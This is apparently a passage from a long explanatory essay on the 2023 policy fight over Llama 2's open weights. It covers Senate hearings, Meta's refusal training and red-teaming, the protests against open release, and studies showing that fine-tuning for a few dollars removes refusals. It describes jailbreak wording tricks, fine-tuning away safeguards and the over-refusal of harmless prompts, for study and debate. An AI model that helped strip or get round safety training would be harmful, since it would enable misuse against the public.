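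The rest of Altman's testimony was less hostile to open source than his critics suggested (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He told one senator that a law should not stop open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale, and told another that regulators should put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He suggested requiring licences for models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents. Still, he saw some benefit in having only a few leading companies, because regulators would have fewer to watch. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who also favoured an agency, warned at the same hearing that rules could keep out "the little players".

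Opponents of licensing gave more weight to Altman's commercial interest in it than to the exemptions he proposed. Within days, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, attacked the idea as Altman's "regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. Andreessen explained such alliances by comparing AI regulation to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists wanted for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted because it would make them rich (Fortune, 2023). His essay "Why AI Will Save the World" came out on the same day as the senators' letter, so neither was written in response to the other. But Andreessen said he had written it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). To people who shared that view, the letter looked like the first step towards restriction, since two senators had criticised Meta for openness weeks after OpenAI's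 chief asked them for licensing.

The fear that licensing would amount to a ban on open models is reasonable even without a conspiracy. An agency that revokes a licence can order a company to switch off a model on its servers, but it can't switch off a million downloaded copies. A regulator that insisted on being able to recall dangerous models could therefore never approve an open model above the licensing threshold, even if it exempted small ones. Whether licensing amounts to a ban depends on where that threshold is, and in 2023 nobody had set one.

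Safety advocates said little publicly about the letter itself, but the senators' questions were close to the advocates' demands, especially that a company assess potential misuse before it publishes a model's weights. The advocates openly supported what the subcommittee did next.

### The July hearing

On 25 July, a week after the release of Llama 2, the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. According to Hendrix's hearing *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal recalled the letter and said Meta had put out the first LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk". He acknowledged that Llama 2 came with more documentation of its safety work, but suspected that Meta was making its decisions for business reasons.

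Bengio went furthest. He said that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, but that anyone could then cheaply tune a published one to act as, for instance, an internet troll. When Blumenthal asked for solutions, Bengio proposed that companies stop releasing such models, which governments could bring about because few companies were able to make them. He had championed open source throughout his career and still thought it good for science, but he wanted governments to define which systems were too dangerous to publish and to keep revising the definition. He also wanted universities to set up AI ethics boards like those in medicine.

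Amodei was more guarded. He thought the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and was not sure he objected to them. He worried about where they were heading, because he expected that within two or three years AI systems might supply the missing knowledge for large biological attacks. A company cannot correct a model once it has published the weights, so he challenged the advocates of openness to find safeguards that users could not easily remove. He also thought "open source" was a misleading name for models on which very large companies spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

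Russell argued that a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets would still be liable if a customer built a bomb, even if the packet carried a warning. The analogy assumes that models like LLaMA are as dangerous as uranium, which was the point in dispute.

Nobody on the panel defended publishing the weights of large models. Hawley came closest when he called it a nightmare for one, two or three corporations to control AI. Supporters of Llama start from the same fear, but Hawley wanted to give citizens the right to sue the companies and did not suggest that the companies give their models away.

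The Center for AI Policy, in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), praised the witnesses and senators for their substantive discussion of threats to human survival. Amodei's company has since had to explain its position on open models. Willison quotes its 2026 statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". That fits Amodei's testimony, in which he asked for mandatory safety tests before any powerful new model was released to the public. Such tests could still keep the strongest models closed if testers had to consider how others might modify the released weights.

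### The September framework

On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page plan for legislation, which AGORA reproduces as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The plan would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. WIRED, in *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), took the plan to mean that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4.

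The framework does not mention open source or published weights, but three of its provisions would have affected them:

- **Licences.** If GPT-4 marked the line, the first LLaMA would have escaped, since it was about as capable as GPT-3. Meta's later models might not have.
- **Export controls.** The senators wanted to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. A file that anyone can download is hard to reconcile with that.
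- **Liability.** Victims could sue AI companies over breaches of privacy and other harms. The text does not settle who would pay if a stranger had altered the model first.

It would also have offered the other side something by requiring developers to disclose information about their training data and give independent researchers the access they need to evaluate models.

In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy backed the licences, arguing that companies cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and asked for more specific criteria in the eventual bill. Industry witnesses disagreed at the subcommittee's next hearing, on 12 September. In Miller's *Transcript* (2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supports licences for advanced models, while William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip-maker Nvidia, stresses that it is too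 late to contain AI, since many models are already open, and that no country controls a choke point in its development. Each position suited the speaker's employer, since Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. The next day the Senate held a forum at which the technology critic Tristan Harris confronted Zuckerberg about Llama 2.

Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress never enacted the framework. At a later subcommittee hearing, he still called it a draft and asked how to improve it (transcript by Tech Policy Press). Hawley returned to the framework's liability part in autumn 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people sue over harm from AI systems as they can over other faulty products (Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025)). In July 2026 the campaign group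 Public Citizen was still protesting that companies built the most powerful AI systems without legally binding federal standards (*An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026)).

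## The open release of Llama 2 and the protest against it

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2. Meta had tried to choose who received the first LLaMA's weights, but anyone who gave their contact details and accepted a licence could download Llama 2's, and most businesses could build products on them for free. The release included chat models that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and base models without that training.

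### The argument inside Meta

Meta's leaders had reason to hesitate. In November 2022 the company had released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, and shut it down after three days of criticism. Galactica had cited papers that did not exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass. Goldman reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024) that LeCun later cited the reaction to such a release as the reason for restricting the first LLaMA.

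The leak of LLaMA brought more criticism, but it also showed how many developers wanted such a model. Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, received messages urging Meta to publish the next one, and the company's leaders debated this in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta's AI research laboratory, argued that an open Llama 2 would improve faster and at lower cost, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something it had given away, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg consulted "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle", according to Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI. LeCun recalls that Zuckerberg then decided to release the model, saying "Okay, we're just going to do it."

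This account comes largely from those who favored the release, and they gave it sixteen months later, when the release looked like a success. Goldman does not name the executives who objected. Their worry about hacking seems, in this account, to be about Meta's liability, and nobody asks what Meta would do if it came to regret the release.

### How Meta trained and tested the refusals

To train the chat models' refusals, Meta had people write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The prompts covered crime, hateful or self-destructive behaviour, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. The writers disguised their requests with role play, false premises, misspellings or other languages, then wrote the safe answer the model should have given. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that after a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed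 than the average writer's, so Meta switched to having people compare the model's own answers.

Meta's researchers also used a method called context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a dangerous prompt, which usually made the answer safer. Then they trained the model to give the safer answer to the prompt alone. The instruction sometimes made a good answer vague, so they kept the new answer only when it scored higher than the old one on their safety-scoring model.

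An example in the Llama 2 paper closely resembles the note from a supposed son that the senators complained about. An early version of the chat model, asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. The final version refused and explained why such emails are wrong.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000. Answers to dangerous prompts became much safer, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. The model wrongly refused only about one ordinary prompt in 2,000. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

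Over 350 people took part in red-teaming Llama 2, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. At first, a tester working on the 7-billion-weight model found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a forbidden answer. After several rounds of testing and retraining, that fell to 0.45. Meta also trained a 34-billion-weight version but held it back for lack of time to red-team it sufficiently. On nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, Meta's researchers wrote only that their findings "were marginal and were mitigated".

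For the final comparison, human raters judged answers to 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety rules. Llama 2-Chat broke them about as often as ChatGPT and Falcon or less, and less often than two other open models, MPT and Vicuna. Touvron and colleagues warned that the rules probably favoured Llama 2-Chat, since Meta had written them. They also ran two automatic tests, with these results:

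| Model | Truthful and informative answers (%) | Toxic outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (base) | 48.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 50.2 | 24.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 64.1 | 0.01 |
| ChatGPT | 78.5 | 0.20 |

This was far more safety work than Meta had reported for the first LLaMA, and it answered part of the senators' criticism. But such red-teaming mainly suits a model on a company's server, where an attacker can only enter prompts. Someone with the weights can also change them. Meta reported no test of how hard it would be to train the refusals away, and researchers soon showed that it could be done cheaply.

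A user could also avoid the refusals by downloading a base model. The largest base model produced toxic text slightly more often than its predecessor. Meta had deliberately left toxic material in the training data, partly because a model trained on hate speech is better at detecting it. It advised developers to add their own safeguards before using a base model, but they could ignore this advice.

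### Meta's case and its supporters

Meta (2023) wrote in its announcement that it believed open release was "safer". Developers and researchers would test the models and solve problems together, and Meta would learn from them and "fix vulnerabilities". The company also said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. The technical paper added the economic argument that other organisations would not have to repeat the 3.3 million processor-hours spent training the Llama 2 models, and that small businesses could use models they could never have built.

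Meta could also point out that Llama 2 was far behind the best AI. On MMLU, the exam-style test, the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9%, close to the 70.0% of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but well below GPT-4's 86.4%. The gap was wider in programming, where Llama 2 solved 29.9% of a set of coding problems, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4.

Andreessen was the best-known accelerationist on the list of supporters that Meta (2023) published with the release. Seven of the roughly one hundred names came from his firm, a16z, including its co-founder Ben Horowitz and the investor Martin Casado. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, also signed. The list does not show who was an accelerationist, because it also included academics from cities such as Kinshasa and Seoul, a minister from the United Arab Emirates and the head of an African digital rights group.

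The statement they signed was much milder than Andreessen's essay of the month before, in which he wanted open source AI to "freely proliferate". It praised "responsible and open innovation" for bringing "visibility, scrutiny and trust". It endorsed opening only "today's Llama models", not every future model, and Meta's announcement also referred to "today's" models. Andreessen could sign because he wanted the release, whatever the reasons given for it. His firm also had a commercial interest because it invests in start-ups that can use a free model.

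### The licence and the name "open source"

Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, users may copy, change and redistribute the model, and they own their changes. A company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release has to ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Very few companies are that large, and a start-up that passes the limit later keeps its rights. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, interpreted the terms as a way to exclude competitors. Users also may not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other language model, and anyone who sues Meta for infringing their intellectual property with Llama 2 loses the licence.

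The acceptable use policy bans many uses, including terrorism, malware, fraud, spam, impersonation, military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta asked people to report violations by email, and it can end an offender's licence, after which the offender must delete the files. Like the first LLaMA's licence, the policy mainly restrains people who are unlikely to do harm, and foreign governments have little to fear from a Californian court. Goldman cites a Reuters report from November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama.

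In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative asked Meta to stop calling Llama 2 "open source". The organisation maintains the standard definition of open source software, which rules out licences that discriminate against particular people or fields of work. Meta's licence failed both tests because it limited use by large companies and banned a list of purposes. The Open Source Initiative objected only to the name, not to Meta protecting itself from competitors. It argued that nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets, it said, and Meta's ban on critical infrastructure might block equally valuable work. It added that even the licence's requirement to obey the law causes trouble where laws conflict or are unjust.

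The Open Source Initiative later wrote a separate definition for AI. It requires developers to publish the weights, the source code and enough information about the training data for others to copy the model, according to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*. Llama doesn't meet it because Meta keeps the data private and restricts use. Meta replied that openness is a matter of degree. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, told Goldman that the critics reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl is good music, and that only a few scientific or low-performing models would meet the definition. But as the Initiative pointed out in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, Llama fails the old software definition too, so Meta's complaint about the new one doesn't justify calling Llama open source.

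The label "open source" has legal value because the European Union's AI Act makes exceptions for open-source models, but The Decoder reported that a policy adviser at the European Parliament had found conflicting definitions in the act. Mark Surman, head of the Mozilla Foundation, warned of "open-washing", in which a company takes credit for openness it does not offer. He wanted developers to be able to rely on a model without depending on Zuckerberg's goodwill.

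The missing training data also matters to Meta's safety argument, which relies on the record of open source software such as Linux, a comparison Zuckerberg would make in 2024. Anyone can read Linux's source code, trace a fault to a particular line and rebuild the program without it. Llama's weights are more like a finished program. Outsiders can run and alter them, but without the training data they can't fully trace where a behaviour came from or rebuild the model without it. The missing data matters more for safety than the limit on large companies, which stops hardly anyone from testing Llama.

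### "Irreversible proliferation"

On 19 September 2023 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called for a demonstration outside Meta's San Francisco office. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), she asked Meta to stop releasing model weights and to take responsibility for harm its AI causes. The protest took place on 29 September, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*.

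The press release, which survives as insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), sets out the full argument. Meta had said it would keep publishing the weights of new models. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and Meta had published a base model without any. Researchers had found that language models could help with phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and biological attacks, and developers were increasingly turning the models into agents that act without human supervision. As the models improved, they would become capable of more harm, and Meta could not recall one that proved dangerous. Elmore therefore wanted regulators to treat AI like medicines and aircraft, which must be safe before release. She rejected what she took to be LeCun's alternative, a "Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI".

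The argument needs only a policy of publishing ever stronger models and a reasonable chance that one of them will be dangerous, whether or not Llama 2 is. But Elmore also called Meta's current models "fundamentally unsafe", and people who shared her worries about AI objected in the comments on her post. One, whom others addressed as Richard, expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm "by a significant margin". He feared that false alarms about them would discredit warnings about stronger models years later, and urged her to protest against the policy instead. Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe and that later ones would be more so. Another commenter did not think Llama was dangerous but planned to attend the protest, because he thought a single biological attack with a later model could outweigh everything gained from openness.

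Elmore had also accused Meta of exploiting the goodwill of the open-source community, citing the Open Source Initiative, which wanted Meta to lift its restrictions on use. Richard pointed out that this amounted to accusing Meta of not being open enough, the opposite of her main complaint, since she wanted it to stop publishing weights altogether. She dropped the point as too confusing.

### LeCun, Hinton and Bengio

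LeCun answered safety campaigners in an autumn 2023 post, reproduced in a forum thread called *Regulate Us!* He thought demands to regulate research treated developers as incompetent, reckless or evil. He called doomsday scenarios "preposterous" because people would give powerful AI objectives that include guardrails, and "we set those guardrails". He also expected AI systems to become the repository of all human knowledge. If campaigners suppressed open models, he argued, a few companies would control that knowledge, which was "the exact opposite" of what the campaigners wanted.

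His point about guardrails addresses the fear of losing control of AI and concerns future systems, since he says that current language models do not pursue objectives in this way. It does little to address the protesters' fear of misuse, because once the weights are public, "we" includes anyone who can download and retrain the model, and a criminal can choose different guardrails. His point about control of knowledge is stronger, but a person could accept it and still want Meta to withhold a particularly dangerous model.

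Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, mocked the case for openness in an argument with LeCun on Twitter that November. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too," he wrote (Benzinga, *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*). In Toronto on 9 February 2024, he said that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports this as a call to ban open-source models.

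Hinton's comparison to nuclear weapons counters the idea that a technology always becomes safer when more people have it. It provides little evidence about whether wider access makes a particular model safer, because people agree that nuclear weapons can destroy cities but disagree about what language models can do. Bombs also need scarce materials that governments can guard, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. If a model ever became as dangerous as Hinton suggests, its spread would be even harder to control than the spread of nuclear weapons.

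In a written statement to the U.S. Senate late in 2023, Bengio noted that people had removed Llama 2's protections "with a small effort and only a few hundred dollars". He concluded that, for now, others could easily make a safe AI system unsafe. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he was not against open models but thought it wrong "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

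### The Mozilla statement

In October 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, hosted the broadest reply to calls for restriction, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, and governments were about to meet at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called these events an important moment in the debate. The joint statement accepted that criminals could abuse open models and that careless developers could misuse them, but argued that the same is true of closed technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the idea that tight private control was the only way to prevent society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

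More than 1,800 people signed, including LeCun, Pineau and Anjney Midha of a16z. But the signatories also included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and Joy Buolamwini, a prominent critic of bias in AI. Narayanan and Biderman, who had both written or spoken about the LLaMA leak, signed too, as did Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which was telling Meta to stop calling Llama open source. The list is good evidence that support for openness reached far beyond accelerationists and Meta's business partners.

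The statement was vague enough for such a broad group to sign. The signers acknowledged having "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and they did not mention weights or say what a developer should do about a model that turns out to be dangerous. A reader could agree with every sentence and still support testing powerful models before publication. The signers were right to reply that closed technology has risks too, but the owner of a closed model can correct it after someone abuses it.

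### Correcting a flaw in a downloaded model

When someone finds a security hole in Linux, programmers fix the code and computers around the world install the update. Some owners are slow to install it, and attackers exploit the delay. But nearly every owner wants the update, because the hole exposes their own machine.

Open weights help with the first step, finding faults. Researchers can search systematically for prompts that defeat a model's refusals and study what happens inside the model when those prompts succeed. Companies can then use the results to improve their next model, whether or not they publish its weights. Correcting a fault is harder than in ordinary software because no single line of code contains it. The usual remedy is more training, which changes many answers at once and can make the model refuse requests it should answer.

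The comparison fails when Meta publishes a corrected model. A hospital that relies on Llama will probably switch if the old version gives bad medical advice. A criminal who wants help with malware has no reason to switch, because the old version's flaw is useful to him and dangerous only to other people. He can keep the old file, or download the new one and train the correction away. Meta's promise to "fix vulnerabilities" therefore applies to flaws that hurt a model's own users but does little against deliberate misuse.

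In its potential for misuse, an openly released AI model is more like a free hacking tool than like Linux. Security researchers publish hacking tools even though criminals use them too and nobody can recall the copies. They can justify this because defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws in their own systems. That justification fits AI models that find software flaws much better than models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

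Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented a group of OpenAI whistleblowers, called the argument from open source software "obviously fallacious", according to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. His dismissal is too sweeping, since outside testing does improve models, but he is right that the argument cannot settle whether dangerous models should be openly released. Like Richard, he thought current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk but worried about later ones.

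By 2026 advocates of openness had conceded Elmore's central premise. In Nvidia's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Meta, a16z, Mozilla and others wrote that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still defended open release, again citing open source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that closed models can also suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

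## Fine-tuning that removed Llama's refusals

Meta's testers had attacked Llama 2-Chat only by writing prompts. By the end of October 2023, a little over three months after the release, two small, overlapping teams had removed almost all of its refusals by retraining it. Most of the researchers belonged to Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, had predicted a wave of personalised spam when LLaMA leaked.

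### Two experiments on Llama 2

In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat into a version they called BadLlama. They compared the two models on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. Llama 2-Chat refused 99.03% of them and BadLlama refused 2.11%. When each model had three tries at every instruction, Llama 2-Chat still refused 98.65% and BadLlama refused none.

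AdvBench is a crude test. The team found that it included 24 slight variations on a single question about building a bomb, and they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals that politely change the subject. They therefore built a second test, RefusalBench, with 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. They wrote some of the requests and had GPT-4 produce similar ones. Three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. BadLlama followed about 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. On eight tests of general ability, it scored close to the original, slightly lower on most and slightly higher on one.

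Gade and colleagues also estimated that training the 13-billion-weight base model would have cost about $553,000 at $1.50 per processor-hour, more than 2,700 times their own budget. Altering Llama 2 was therefore easily affordable for people who could never have paid to train it.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to all three sizes of the chat model, the largest of which was the most capable open-weight model at its release. They again spent less than $200, this time with a single graphics processor, by using the low-cost fine-tuning method that had made Alpaca affordable for hobbyists. The altered 70-billion-weight model refused 5 of AdvBench's 520 instructions.

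### The largest model before and after

The results for the 70-billion-weight model on RefusalBench and two standard tests of ability are the clearest in this line of work:

| Measure | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on RefusalBench | 744 of 783 (95%) | 5 of 783 (0.6%) |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

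The original model complied with 39 of the 783 requests and the altered model with 778. Five refusals is a small number, so the true refusal rate for requests like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.5%, but that difference would not matter to anyone deciding whether to release a model. Lermen and colleagues had a person read every answer from the altered model and add any refusals that the search for stock phrases had missed. They also tried 103 requests about copyright, a subject absent from their training examples, and the model refused only about a dozen, so it had not simply memorised answers to the kinds of request it was trained on.

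The altered model scored one point higher than Llama 2-Chat on each ability test, which is too little to count as an improvement. Removing the refusals therefore did not make the model less capable on these tests.

Neither figure measures the quality of the harmful answers. Lermen and colleagues give an example in which they asked for a newspaper article claiming that smoking carries no real health risks. The altered model made up a reassuring study but then wrote that smoking causes lung cancer and "is still a dangerous habit". That counts as compliance, even though the article contradicts the claim it was supposed to make. Meta had used a request for a scam email to demonstrate its safety training. BadLlama answered that request with a familiar scam, a letter from a bank director offering a share of a dead businessman's deposit.

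Users could also get past the refusals without fine-tuning. When Lermen and colleagues added a simple trick to the wording of each AdvBench prompt, the unaltered chat models refused only 35–55% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore added less to what a moderately clever user could already do than the drop in refusals from 95% to under 1% suggests. The added effect was still large, and fine-tuning made such tricks unnecessary.

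### From $200 to $2.50

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. That July, Volkov (2024), also at Palisade, reported in *Badllama 3* that removing the refusals took five minutes and under $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight version, and 45 minutes and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version. Newer methods cut the times to one minute and 30 minutes, respectively. Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025.

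The cost fell from $200 to $2.50 partly because the earlier budget also paid for the training examples, which Volkov reused. By this point, though, the price hardly mattered, because one person can alter a model and everyone else can download the result. According to Volkov, a good version of the larger Llama 3 with its refusals removed was public 20 days after Meta's release.

### Why a little training is enough

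So small an effort could undo Meta's work even though Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat on thousands of written examples and more than a million comparisons. Fine-tuning changes the weights θ by an amount Δθ that lowers the sum of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ) over the new examples. Ordinary training lowers the same quantity, but fine-tuning counts it only over the answers.

The model has little to learn from the new examples, because Meta's safety training made refusals more likely without erasing what the base model could do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and others, who concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps. If that is right, someone who wants to remove the refusals only has to make them less likely again.

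Gade and colleagues concluded that safety fine-tuning "cannot be considered an effective defense against language model misuse". Lermen and colleagues limited the claim to models whose weights are public, and urged developers to test what a model can be fine-tuned to do before deciding to release it. The Center for AI Safety provided computing support to both teams. To prevent misuse, the teams withheld their altered models and training examples, so nobody could repeat their experiments exactly. Other researchers have since obtained the same result on many other models using their own methods, so the finding is well supported.

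The conclusion applies to people who want to misuse a model. Refusals still help other users, such as a distressed person who asks a chatbot about self-harm. But in the same month, a Princeton-led team found that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken even this protection.

### Ten examples and a closed model

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested the smallest Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI let customers upload examples to fine-tune a copy of the model on its servers and use that copy, but didn't give them the weights. The researchers spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, after which it would carry out nearly any harmful instruction. They judged this on 330 requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, with GPT-4 scoring the answers.

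OpenAI could try to screen out harmful examples, so Qi and colleagues wrote ten more that contained nothing objectionable and only taught the model to put obedience first. These also worked on both models. Fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets, including the one Stanford made for Alpaca, weakened the refusals too, though less. A company that customises a model as a homework helper could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing.

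A defender of Llama can fairly take this as evidence that the fault lies in refusal training, which is just as shallow in a closed model. But opening the weights still makes a difference, because OpenAI can read the uploaded examples, test the fine-tuned model and withdraw access to it. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, which gave the company a chance to act on them. Meta could take no such action on copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. The ten inoffensive examples show that screening can fail, but a provider that misses them can still withdraw the customer's access later. The comparison also applies only if a closed developer offers fine-tuning, which it can choose not to do.

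### The base models were already public

Meta published Llama 2's base models on the same day as the chat models, and nobody had to remove refusals from the base models. On this view, the BadLlama team removed a safeguard that people could already avoid, and developers had already done so. Gade and colleagues found "uncensored" versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon on Hugging Face, and the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 that ranked highest among them on the site's leaderboard refused only 13% of AdvBench's instructions. Volkov adds that most open-weight models had no safety training in the first place.

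Later measurements support this reply. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered base and chat models in several ways and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Answers scored higher if they were specific and convincing as well as compliant. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each model's most harmful score was between 0.86 and 0.90, whether it began as a base or a chat model. The Llama 3 chat models were slightly more harmful than the base models, apparently because their answers were better. In Qwen3, a Chinese model family, the base models were more harmful.

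The reply is correct, and it counts against exaggerated reactions to BadLlama, but it is a poor defence of Meta. If the base model gives an attacker nearly everything, the months of red-teaming on the chat model protected the public from misuse even less than the fine-tuning experiments suggested. Meta therefore had to decide whether the abilities in the weights were safe to publish without any refusals.

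### Compliance is not capability

A model that agrees to help with a crime may not be able to give useful help. Volkov warns that a model could have a perfect compliance score and still "output gibberish", and Lermen and colleagues accepted that the models available at the time had limited potential for misuse.

When Hossain and colleagues altered Qwen3-8B to be as harmful as possible on their scale, with no other constraint, its accuracy on a demanding exam-style test fell from 59% to 18%. For their main results, they therefore counted only alterations that lowered a model's exam score by at most a tenth.

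In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure a model's compliance with dangerous requests and its knowledge of the related science together. They multiplied the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on exam questions about that science. The exam questions are harmless, so a model will answer them even if it refuses dangerous requests. A model scores zero if it always refuses dangerous requests or gets every exam question wrong. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's scores before and after its refusals are removed. In the Llama 3 family, which runs from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the gap widened as the models grew, because removing the refusals exposed more knowledge in the larger models.

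The product overstates what weak models can do. The exam has four choices per question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. Knowing facts from a textbook is also very different from being able to make anything with them. The trend with model size is more reliable than any single value because guessing helps small and large models alike.

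Hacking is a more direct test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It was worse at them than the best American models, which the institutes tested with their outer safeguards switched off. In a simulated break-in with 32 steps, K3 completed 17 on average and the leading models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, K3 never took full control of the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

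However, K3 did complete the whole break-in in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into, but a criminal can run the model many times. Within months, Moonshot had a successor that was far better at exploiting software flaws.

Because compliance is different from capability, the BadLlama results don't show that Llama 2 was dangerous in 2023. They still support the researchers' main point that if removing refusals costs only a few dollars, an open model's safety depends on what it can do, which changes with every release. Other researchers tried to answer the separate question of whether an altered Llama actually helped anyone plan an attack, using a pandemic virus as the test case.

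### Good reasons to want fewer refusals

Many people who remove refusals mean no harm. Llama 2-Chat refused some harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, and novelists, historians and security testers ask about subjects that really are dangerous as part of their work. The two government institutes could measure what the American models were able to do only once the models' safeguards no longer interfered. Dombrowski and colleagues call open models' safeguards trivial to subvert, but they also consider the freedom to modify these models their core advantage, because it lets people adapt a model to a particular job and keep private data on their own machines.

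This is a good argument against treating every "uncensored" model as a weapon, and against a law that bans fine-tuning. It is less relevant to whether to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, because the novelist and the poisoner download the same file. A closed provider can make exceptions for people it has checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology that it keeps from everyone else. That is safer, but it lets a company decide whether a user's reasons are good enough, which defenders of open release have objected to all along.

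### Training that resists tampering

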